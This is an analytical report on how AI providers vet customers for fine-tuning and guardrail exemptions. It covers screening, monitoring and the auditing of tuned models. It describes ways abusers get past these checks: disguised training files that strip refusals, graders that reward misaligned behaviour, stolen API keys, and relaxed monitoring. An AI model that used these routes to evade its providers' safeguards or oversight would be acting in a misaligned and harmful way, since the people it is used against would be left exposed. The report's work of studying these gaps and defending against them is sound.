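In January 2023 Microsoft made Azure OpenAI, its service for selling access to OpenAI's models, generally available, but companies still had to apply. Applicants described their use case and planned application on a form, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Microsoft said it might refuse, for example, an app that let people generate anything on any topic without signing in. That design is risky even if the applicant means well, because nobody could tell who was using the app. A form can describe a product's design fairly well, so reviewers had a solid basis for judging this part of an application.

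Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* required customers to attest to every use they planned and limited them to those uses. To add another, they had to submit a second form. Microsoft could ask customers to reconfirm their answers and had sole discretion over whom to admit. Azure sold fine-tuning as part of the same service, so customers who wanted it also had to register, but the policy set no separate test for it.

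Microsoft did not say who read the forms. It told applicants to expect an answer in five to ten business days and rejected forms that came from personal email addresses.

Once customers picked a model, the form showed a list of uses to choose from. This made applications easy to compare, but it also showed dishonest applicants which answers were acceptable. Microsoft's form for government customers, *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, lists two possible reasons for refusal, being ineligible and applying from a personal email address, and neither concerns the customer's purpose. If every use on the list is acceptable, a reviewer has little reason to reject an applicant who picks one.

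Registration gave Microsoft a specific promise to enforce. If a customer registered a support assistant and then used the model to write malware, the customer would have broken its terms, and Microsoft would not have needed to argue about what the general policy meant. But Microsoft relied on abuse monitoring to detect such violations.

### From access to the removal of protections

By June 2026 Microsoft treated all Azure customers as eligible for the models it sells and allowed any use consistent with its terms and code of conduct. Customers had to submit a form only to access a model that Microsoft had designated as limited access, or to ask to turn off guardrails or change abuse monitoring. Any customer could adjust how severe content had to be before the guardrails blocked it, but switching them off, even partly, required approval. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an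 eligible programme could request that approval.

For most models, then, Microsoft had stopped reviewing requests for access and now reviewed requests to remove a model's protections. A sensible argument for this is that a customer with the filters on and monitoring in place can do less damage, and Microsoft has a fair chance of seeing it. Far fewer customers ask to remove those protections, so reviewers can spend more time on each. Microsoft's policy page doesn't give a reason for the change, but when Rahimi (2023) asked about filter changes on the company's forum, a Microsoft employee guessed that the company reserved them for managed customers because of the higher risk of misuse. The drawback is that Microsoft no longer has a list of registered uses to compare with what most customers do.

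The limited-access route still applies to some new models. Microsoft required registration for GPT-5 at its Azure launch. It released GPT-6 Astra through a limited-access programme on 3 September 2026, and by 14 September had changed its announcement to call the model generally available. Customers may still have had to fill in a form, since the 2023 service required one even though it was generally available. These launches concern using a model. The nearest equivalent for retraining one is reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which Microsoft (2026) moved to a "gated" general release in May. It is available only by invitation, and Microsoft tells interested customers to contact their account team.

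Approval to turn off abuse monitoring is harder to justify from a customer's stated purpose. Normally, authorised Microsoft employees can read content that automatic systems have flagged. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Some customers don't want Microsoft to process their data this way, or have no legal right to allow it. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* explains that these customers can attest to specific uses and apply for an exemption. Once Microsoft approves one, it stores no prompts or answers from that customer's subscription, so it lacks the records that could show whether the customer described its use truthfully.

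Customers apply for exemptions from guardrails and monitoring on separate forms, so they may get one without the other. Having both matters most for a fine-tuned model. If tuning has weakened the model's refusals, the filters outside the model are the next barrier, and monitoring is how Microsoft would find out that both had failed. Microsoft limits the risk by accepting applications mainly from companies its account teams already know. This is a reasonable precaution, but it can mean that a case is decided before anyone considers the customer's purpose, as Garcia Munoz found when asking on behalf of a sexual-health non-profit (*Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, 2024).

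### Evidence that can support a purpose

Anthropic asks for much more evidence in its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes Claude's blocks on security work for approved customers. The programme covers the use of Claude rather than fine-tuning, but it is a useful example because Anthropic publishes what it accepts as proof.

The company launched the programme in April 2026 with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked requests into two categories. Approval lifted the blocks on high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, which are also part of a defender's job. It did not lift them on prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, which have almost no legitimate purpose.

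In October Anthropic merged this programme with Project Glasswing, through which organisations that secure critical software had access to its most cyber-capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that resulted.

| Tier | Work it permits | What applicants supply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Proof of identity, a description of their security work and, for organisations, a statement that they have certain security controls | Two days |
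| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | The same, with stricter controls and proof that the team does this work | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Proof of authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access does not let them do | None |

To qualify for Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. Anthropic prefers links to registries it can check, and says a LinkedIn profile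 or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These requirements make it much harder to apply with an invented company.

Such evidence shows reviewers what work an organisation has done. This makes its stated purpose believable, but individual employees may still use the access for something else. The method also depends on the certificates and public records that exist for the security testing profession. A company that wants to tune a model to sort insurance claims could prove that it is an insurer, but no registry would confirm how it plans to use the model.

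Anthropic can reject an honest applicant whose documents are in order. It also considers the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because the capabilities are more likely to be passed on or used for other purposes. For the top tier, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government.

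### What approval permits

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, and the mass destruction of data or devices. It also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule does not cover people who hide their intent.

The level of access a customer is approved for can determine whether a model's safeguards block an attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These results fit the design, since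 Defense Access is not meant for attacks. But anyone who wrongly persuades Anthropic to grant them Red Team Access gets a capable attack tool. The test doesn't show how well the blocks that remain under Red Team Access work, because no attempt triggered them.

The only public account that bears on this question is discouraging. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, wrote that Anthropic approved him within days and that his account then still produced output the programme forbids. This is one practitioner's unverified report about the April version and an older model. If it is accurate, the failure was mostly in the safeguards, since correctly reviewing an application doesn't keep the model within the limits afterwards.

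The access an applicant receives can also be broader than the purpose it gives. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a customer posted online in September, said that Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards to allow "the cyber use cases you described". But the programme had only one level of access at the time, and its help page described lifting blocks on dual-use work in general, so a customer who described malware analysis would apparently have been able to write exploits too.

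### When the purpose changes

In 2023 and 2024, Azure customers had to register a new use before starting it. Under the 2026 policy, most customers can start a new use without telling Microsoft or undergoing a review, as long as the use stays within the general terms.

Anthropic's programme still requires a customer approved for its own security work to get separate approval for each service or product it later offers to clients. The first approval covers only the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the customer's own staff run the model and review everything the client receives. In October it was not yet considering products built on the relaxed model. It has since opened applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but not for products in which users can write their own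 prompts. A company that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

That line is easy to write down, but other changes, such as a new manager with different priorities, are harder to define. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, but its rules set no schedule for new reviews. Instead, it relies on monitoring what customers do, so it requires them to let it retain data. This requirement kept the programme off Amazon Bedrock for most customers, because Bedrock did not support human review of automatic warnings. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations whose data the company did not keep, but customers with an exemption for its most powerful models can now join without retention. This puts Anthropic in a position closer to Microsoft's after Microsoft has switched off monitoring.

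### What training data and graders add

Fine-tuning gives a reviewer better evidence than an application form, because the customer has to hand over examples of the behaviour it wants. Suppose a company says it is building a support assistant for a bank, but its training file contains hundreds of answers about evading antivirus software. A reviewer would approve the job based on the form alone, but would stop within minutes of reading the file. Even when the file matches the form, it is more precise, since it contains the requests the company expects and the answers it considers good.

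A grader can reveal just as much about the customer's purpose. In OpenAI's example of a company that automates security questionnaires, the grader gives half the credit for the right label and half for a good explanation, and a reader could work out most of the purpose from those rules. A grader that gave full marks whenever the model answered and none when it refused would expose the customer's aim, whatever the customer had written on the form. When the grader is another model, the customer's instructions to it are ordinary text that a reviewer can read.

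Reviewing training files can reveal a change of purpose that the customer hasn't reported, because each new fine-tuning job brings new data. However, a customer can still put a finished model into a different product without another job. Reading the files also takes more staff time and exposes more confidential material than reading a one-paragraph statement of purpose.

A malicious customer can also prepare a training file that looks innocent. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer may run the scoring program on its own servers, so the provider sees the scores but not the rules behind them.

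The opposite mistake happens when a reviewer sees the data without the purpose. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft's forum for help after a fine-tuning job failed because the data contained violent content. Her organisation needed those examples to train a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. Microsoft had already approved its request to modify the content filters, but the approval applied to deployed models, and the automatic check on training data still ran. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* confirms that customers can't change the thresholds of these checks and that their own filter settings don't affect them. In this single account, the application and the data were reviewed separately. A person with both could have seen why a classifier for violent content needs violent examples.

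## How much misuse vetting can prevent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft describe their checks in some detail but do not appear to have published how many dangerous applicants they turn away. A hypothetical example can still show which facts matter most and how much misuse a good review could prevent.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply to fine-tune a model, and 20 of them intend harm. The provider's review stops 80% of the harmful applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. It therefore stops 16 harmful applicants and admits 4, while refusing 499 honest applicants and admitting 9,481.

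Only 16 of the 515 refused applicants, about 3%, are dangerous. The review has a low error rate, but honest applicants are so much more common that it refuses about 31 of them for every dangerous one. A provider might still accept this if a single abuser could do great damage.

Honest customers can also have their access stolen. If thieves take over 0.1% of honest accounts each year, that is about nine accounts a year, more than twice the number of abusers who passed the review. After three years, thieves would have taken over about 28 accounts, assuming the number of customers stays the same. A more accurate review would not prevent these thefts, because the customers themselves are honest.

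These results depend on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who mean harm. Only the base rate varies across the table. The fractions are averages over many groups of applicants.

| Harmful applicants per 10,000 | Stopped | Admitted | Honest applicants refused | Dangerous share of all refusals | Honest accounts stolen per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 500 | 0.3% | 9.5 |
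| 20 | 16 | 4 | 499 | 3% | 9.5 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% | 9.3 |

Stolen accounts outnumber abusers who pass vetting as long as fewer than about 47 in 10,000 applicants intend harm. Outsiders do not know the real rate for any fine-tuning service. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure covers people using Claude, not applicants for fine-tuning, and calculating a rate would also require the total number of accounts.

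### Abusers who never apply

The example so far leaves out deterrence. Suppose ten of the 20 abusers stay away rather than show a passport. If the review still stops 80% of the rest, it stops eight and admits two, so the check keeps out 18 of the 20. But the provider would record eight correct refusals and 499 wrong ones. A check that deters many abusers therefore looks worse in the provider's records than one that deters nobody.

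The abusers who stay away are probably the least prepared. If the review catches only 60% of the ten who still apply, it admits four, the same number as it would without deterrence.

There is little evidence on whether vetting deters misuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tying access to verified identities, declared purposes and records does, but it is about renting large amounts of computing power, not fine-tuning. It also proposes a scheme rather than evaluating one, so it cannot show how many people such a scheme has deterred.

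An abuser who stays away or is refused may do the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and that the people behind it may use several AI models. Someone who cannot fine-tune a hosted model can download and fine-tune a weaker one. The 16 refusals in the example therefore prevent only the extra harm that the hosted model would have made possible. That extra harm is largest when the hosted model is at the frontier and small when it is a year or two old.

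### Which harms a review can reach

The 80% figure applies only to customers who apply in bad faith. A review does much less to stop misuse by customers whose purpose changes later, because their original answers were true. The record of those answers makes it easier to end access, but only once somebody notices the change.

Identity checks and application forms do almost nothing about account theft. A provider can make strong sign-in rules a condition of approval, as OpenAI does for its cyber models, but the protection then comes from those rules rather than from the provider's judgement about the customer.

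Vetting does not stop honest customers from accidentally weakening their model's refusals. If 1% of them did so, which is another invented number, a provider with no vetting would have 20 abusers, about ten stolen accounts and about 100 accidentally damaged models. With the review, it would have four, nine and 95. A review that stops 80% of abusers would therefore cut the number of problems by about a sixth, and part of that cut would come from turning honest customers away. This count weights accidents and deliberate abuse equally. Accidents are usually less harmful, so the cut in actual harm could be much larger.

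### Stolen access to Azure OpenAI

People can steal access from approved customers. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content on its Azure OpenAI service. The owners of the keys had presumably been approved, since customers still had to register at the time. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the thieves took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They offered other people a simple program for making images through the stolen access, and used the service to produce thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

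In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants the following February and placed them in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, and it said it was preparing criminal referrals. These are Microsoft's allegations, not court findings.

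The defendants' group had collected exposed credentials from public sources, although Microsoft did not know exactly how it obtained every key. Application forms and identity checks could not have stopped the defendants, because they never applied. Checks on the real customers could not have helped much either, since those customers were who they claimed to be.

Microsoft describes abuse of an image model, not of fine-tuning. But its complaint places fine-tuning in the layer of the service that customers reach with API keys, and model deployment in a separate layer. If that description is right, a thief might have been able to start a fine-tuning job but would perhaps have needed further permissions to deploy the tuned model.

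Microsoft claims its legal action had a powerful deterrent effect. Its evidence is that members of the group speculated about who the defendants were, and that suspected members emailed its lawyers to blame each other. This suggests that some members feared exposure, but not that fewer people stole keys afterwards. The lawsuit also identified people who had avoided vetting, so it is not evidence that vetting deters anyone.

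Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes one person who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Another attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the legitimate owner, so a provider that relaxes its monitoring of approved customers would make such attacks easier.

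### People and organisations that looked legitimate

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to members of Project Glasswing. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the group relied on a person who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* added that the group had used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attracting attention. Anthropic had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

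Of the AI cases, this is the closest to an approved person abusing their approval, although it involved using a model rather than fine-tuning one, and neither article describes any damage. It also shows that an approved organisation can include people the developer knows little about. Deeper access would increase the risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside testers who can fine-tune a model could learn how to get around its protections, then leak that knowledge or misuse it themselves. It suggests confidentiality agreements and rules of engagement, which work best on organisations with a reputation to protect.

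Some of the misuse Anthropic found came from people with a real business or profession. One Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic noted that the studio's instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary companion app's, and that nobody could see the deception from a single conversation. A reviewer who read an application for a "companion app" would probably have seen nothing wrong.

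In another case, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the consultant was working with the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on other models on local machines, so Anthropic could ban the account but not stop the surveillance. An identity check might have passed the consultant as a real person with a real profession.

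The hardest cases to judge involved working scientists. Anthropic described five research projects that could support biological weapons, but it did not claim that the scientists intended harm. One user wanted help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work might help develop a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic looked further partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. This is a good argument for use-case review, because knowing the institution gave Anthropic information that the request alone did not.

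These scientists had not passed such a review. They were in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and they got in through resellers or by disguising their location. Anthropic banned the operator of one reseller platform, who was back within days. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show how common each kind of misuse is.

Software signing, in which a trusted service vouches for who published a program, offers a clearer example of abusers passing checks. internetcases' *Computer Crime*, a lawyer's account of a New York court opinion from May 2026, says that criminals got past identity checks with shell companies and forged government IDs. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 of their certificates in October 2025 without stopping them. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), which appears to concern the same group, reported that the group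 later tried to move its operations and customers to another signing service. The parallel with fine-tuning is only partial, because a model provider can switch off a model it hosts, but a signed program runs outside the signing service's control.

### No known case among vetted fine-tuning customers

None of these cases involves a customer that a provider vetted for fine-tuning and later caught misusing the tuned model. If such a case is public, it has drawn little attention.

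This absence is very weak evidence about whether vetting works. OpenAI's private beta for GPT-5 fine-tuning had "dozens of customers", taken here as 50. At the invented rate of 20 abusers per 10,000 applicants, a random group of 50 would have about a 90% chance of containing no abusers. With the review, the chance rises to about 98%, so a clean record is the most likely result either way. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one customer in 1,000 was an abuser, a provider would need about 3,000 customers with no abuse among them and a reliable way of detecting abuse.

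A case may also stay out of public view because the provider did not notice a customer weakening a model's refusals, or because it ended the contract quietly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) said that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that count does not show how many other abusers the company found or missed. Still, the absence of public cases makes it harder to claim that vetted fine-tuning customers have already caused a large and well-publicised disaster.

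### The case for vetting and the case against

Vetting seems to work best when a provider has few customers and knows them well. With 50 customers and the hypothetical theft rate, thieves would take over one account about every 20 years. Staff could read the training files and test each tuned model by hand, which would also catch some accidents. The customers would be established companies, which are easy to trace and have much to lose.

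Some evidence from model use suggests that limiting access helps protect a model from being copied. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos, which is not open to the public, while seven Chinese AI labs had run copying campaigns against its generally available models. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Good safeguards may also protect a model without limits on access. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, which is generally available, but gave up after Anthropic's cyber safeguards interfered.

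Anthropic concluded that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It reasoned, much as OpenAI did about vetting cyber defenders, that a filter cannot reliably judge intent from the request alone. A reviewer who knows the person's institution may do better, provided the developer also keeps enough data to notice misuse afterwards. This argument is about using models, but it applies at least as well to fine-tuning, where a customer could train the model to answer such requests every time.

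The main objection is that vetting may stop minor abusers and miss the dangerous ones. Anthropic observed that people who state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, and that more capable ones make their requests look harmless. In the worked example, suppose 18 of the 20 abusers are petty fraudsters and the other two are skilled enough to do 50 times as much damage each. If the review stops 16 of the fraudsters and neither skilled abuser, it stops 80% of abusers but prevents only about 14% of the harm. The provider's statistics would look the same if the 16 people stopped had included both skilled abusers.

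Choosing 50 customers from the 10,000 applicants also means turning away more than 9,900 honest ones. Even if the provider drew the 50 at random, it would have only about a one in ten chance of admitting an abuser, so most of the safety comes from admitting few customers rather than from the reviewers' skill. A provider that admits thousands of customers loses that protection and needs to catch misuse in the training data, the tuned model or the way customers use it.

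## Checks on the training data, the tuned model and its use

After accepting a customer, a provider can still guard against harmful fine-tuning by rejecting the training data, testing the tuned model before release, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring how the customer uses it, and switching it off. Microsoft has described each of these steps for Azure.

### Before the model is released

When Microsoft opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning on Azure, it gave two reasons for checking each job. Customers worried about accidentally removing the model's protections, and Microsoft wanted to stop people from deliberately adapting a powerful model to do harm. The same checks serve both purposes because they cover the data and the model, not the customer's motives.

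Azure first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. The scan also covers the validation file, a set of examples the customer holds back to measure progress. Ayala's classifier job failed because of its validation file.

If the data passes, Azure trains the model and then tests it in simulated conversations, rating its replies in the same four categories. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes its testing tools in general. A specially tuned copy of GPT-4o plays the attacker, and the tools calculate a defect rate, the share of test cases that exceed a severity threshold. If 8 of 200 replies exceeded it, the defect rate would be 4%. Azure blocks the release of a tuned model that produces harmful replies above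 an acceptable rate, but Microsoft doesn't specify that rate in its description of the process. A model that behaves well on most subjects and badly on one can also have a low defect rate.

Customers pay nothing for a job that fails either check. This is fair to honest customers, but it also lets a dishonest one try again for free, with a hint about what went wrong. Microsoft could notice a customer who keeps failing, since it logs whether each model was fit for release. But it keeps nothing else from the evaluation, so if a tuned model were later involved in abuse, Microsoft could not tell from the log how close the model had come to failing.

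Microsoft's 2025 description, labelled a preview, covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. By June, Microsoft also let customers tune the GPT-4.1 models, and it later added GPT-5. The company probably tests newer models too. Customers can pause a tuning job on a reasoning or non-reasoning model and use the partly trained result after Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on it. It isn't clear whether the categories and thresholds are the same for every model.

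OpenAI runs similar checks on its own platform, and customers have complained of false alarms. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. The customer had run the file through OpenAI's moderation model at a very sensitive setting, and it had flagged nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reported that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed the safety evaluations, with identical settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

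### After release

Azure's guardrails, which tuning doesn't alter, filter both the prompts sent to a tuned model and the answers it gives. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, the default threshold for both hate and violence is medium severity. Customers can configure the guardrails within the approval rules already described.

Abuse monitoring looks for patterns that a filter judging one message at a time would miss. Microsoft divides it into four steps:

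1. Classifiers label harmful prompts and answers and rate how severe they are.
2. A scoring system looks at the customer's behaviour over time. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, and so do signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get past the model's refusals.
3. Flagged content may go to a second review, usually by another AI model. Microsoft's staff step in when the automatic review isn't confident enough or isn't available.
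4. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it can suspend or end access when the abuse is severe or keeps happening, or when the customer doesn't deal with it.

Monitoring examines prompts and answers, so it works the same way however the customer trained the model. But it can detect a harmful pattern only after some harmful answers have reached the customer.

The provider holds the tuned model's weights, so it can withdraw the model, but it may also act against the customer as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for GPT-5, though it covers use of the model rather than fine-tuning. OpenAI classifies requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

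OpenAI can also block one end user without blocking the rest of the organisation, if the customer sends a coded identifier with each person's requests. It recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. It can't currently unblock an identifier, so someone blocked by mistake stays blocked unless the customer gives them a new one. Blocking access doesn't recover anything the model has already produced.

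### Dangers outside the four categories

Azure's four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) come from ordinary content moderation. They don't clearly cover some of the dangers that worry frontier developers most, such as technical advice on growing a pathogen or writing malware. Microsoft's default guardrails also check for protected material, such as copyrighted text, and for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input. Neither check covers biology or cyberattacks.

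The benchmark that Qi and colleagues built does include malware, so a model could fail that test badly and still do well on Azure's.

Other checks fill part of the gap. OpenAI's error message for an unsafe training file refers to its usage policies in general, which cover much more than four categories. OpenAI's checks on GPT-5 currently look for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, but only in requests, not in training data. A customer who trained a model on dangerous biology might therefore be caught only after starting to use it, and only if the provider runs such a check on tuned models.

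Developers can also try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the base model's original training data or remove it from the model afterwards. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, warns that customers can undo this by adding the knowledge back through fine-tuning. Removed knowledge may come back after training on even a small dataset. A provider that relies on this protection has more reason to check customers' training data for biology and cyber content.

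### Why graders are harder to screen

A scanner can check the answers in a supervised training file, but it may find only harmless questions in a reinforcement file. In reinforcement training, what the model learns depends on which answers the grader rewards.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained o3-mini on 6,000 synthetic prompts through an internal version of the company's reinforcement fine-tuning service. Some graders rewarded vulnerable code or inaccurate advice, and others rewarded secure code or accurate advice. Models trained with the good graders never showed emergent misalignment, and the bad graders did not always cause it. One run that rewarded incorrect health advice collapsed, and the model neither learned to score well nor showed any misalignment.

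A grader may be hard to assess even when the provider can read it. A grader written as code takes more work to understand than one that checks for an exact answer. When the grader is itself a model, a reviewer has to judge what its instructions will encourage the model being tuned to do over thousands of attempts.

OpenAI screens training and test files automatically, and customers can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again. This is sensible for supervised training, where the same file produces much the same behavior each time. In reinforcement training, the same file can produce quite different behavior with a new grader, so a provider would need to review the grader for every job.

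Honest customers can also write bad graders. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to inspect answers during training and give some credit for safety, but a provider can't assume that every customer will do so. Testing the finished model matters more here, because the test doesn't depend on how the model learned its behaviour.

### Auditing a tuned model before release

Researchers have repeatedly got disguised training data past providers' screening. Several recent projects have therefore tried to detect harmful tuning by examining the data and the tuned model together, or by comparing the tuned model with the original.

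In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data, question the original and tuned models, and run tests before giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on 13 models, eight harmful and five benign, that they had tuned through OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at two limits on false alarms.

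| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful questions | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The data, its own questions and a test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
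| The data and its own questions, with the results of ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The standard test, the nearest equivalent to Azure's check on the finished model, did badly on its own. The agent did much better when it could read the data first and use what it found to decide what to ask the model. Azure describes the data scan and the model test as separate steps, each with its own pass mark, so connecting them might be an easy improvement.

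An audit like this could reduce the number of cases that people need to examine. In the worked example, vetting admitted 4 abusers and 9,481 honest customers. If each submitted one job, the audit's best setting would catch about two of the four abusers and flag about 95 honest customers. Only about one flag in 43 would point to an abuser, but staff could read 97 files far more easily than 9,485.

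That estimate is rough, because the researchers had only five honest models, and a 1% rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. They had also picked difficult cases on both sides. Some alarms on honest models were justified. For example, a model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests that it should have refused. Such an alarm would count as false in the statistics, but it would warn an honest customer about accidental damage, which vetting can't detect.

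Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on the more powerful Claude Opus 4 made it refuse some of the material. A provider that wants its best model to audit dangerous data may have to relax that model's safeguards first.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) instead compares the internal numbers that the original and tuned models compute as they read the same 10 to 30 prompts. The method filters out changes that reflect writing style and adds up the rest. In the main experiment, which used a model with half a billion parameters, it caught every version tuned on data in which 1% of the examples were harmful medical advice. Methods that relied on the models' answers found nothing at that level. The false-alarm rate was below 2.5% because of where Parekh set the threshold.

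These results look much better than those of Egler and colleagues, but the test was easier in important ways, using small models and mainly one kind of harm. The method did noticeably worse on one of the four models. It also needs honestly tuned models for comparison, so a provider with thousands of customers would have to decide what normal tuning looks like for a bank, a hospital and a games company. The study is a preprint by one author, and its figures may not hold for a frontier model.

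Both methods suit a provider, which has the weights and usually the data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers an auditor who has neither and can only query the two models and see the probabilities they give to the most likely next words. The auditor uses these probabilities to search a fixed list of candidate tasks for the one that someone tampered with. The method assumes that the list contains the right task, which is a strong assumption when a customer could have trained the model for anything. Still, an outside auditor could use it without seeing a customer's confidential data.

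### When trust replaces oversight

Customers that pass extra vetting can sometimes turn off technical checks, although vetting and checks are supposed to back each other up. On Azure, approved customers can switch off guardrails and human review of flagged content. Microsoft acknowledges that abuse detection "may be less accurate" without that review.

Suppose 100 harmful jobs pass vetting, checks before release stop half of them, and guardrails and monitoring together stop 80% of the rest. Then 10 succeed. If the same customers were allowed to turn off guardrails and monitoring completely, 50 would succeed. With these invented percentages, each vetting mistake does five times as much damage when the customer is exempt. For the harm per customer to stay the same, abusers would have to be one-fifth as common among exempt customers as among others.

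The added risk from turning off Azure's guardrails depends on the kind of harm. The guardrails and Azure's checks before release cover many of the same categories, so a fine-tuning job whose harm falls outside those categories may pass both. Turning off the guardrails would change little for that job but a lot for a model trained to produce violent or sexual content. The provider should also expect abusers to seek exemptions more often than honest customers do, because abusers gain more from them.

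The scan that frustrated Ayala also gives Microsoft some protection against its own mistakes, because one wrong approval cannot remove every check. Microsoft relies more on approval in reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which it offers only to approved customers, unless it also reviews the graders or audits the finished models.

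## Custom models built by the developer with a chosen partner

Customers who tune GPT-5 on Azure need Microsoft's approval, but they set up the training themselves. In a custom-model partnership, the developer's staff train a model for one customer or help the customer train it. Unlike an automatic scan, the staff can ask what the data is for and change course if something looks wrong. These partnerships are rare and expensive, and most of the public information about them comes from the companies involved.

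### OpenAI's custom models programme

OpenAI launched its programme in November 2023. *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) invited organisations to apply to work with a dedicated group of OpenAI researchers, who would train a version of GPT-4 for each organisation's field. The programme was meant for organisations with at least billions of tokens of their own data, and OpenAI warned that it would be "very limited (and expensive)". The announcement listed no safety criteria. The cost and the amount of data needed would have been the main obstacles for someone who wanted a model to write malware.

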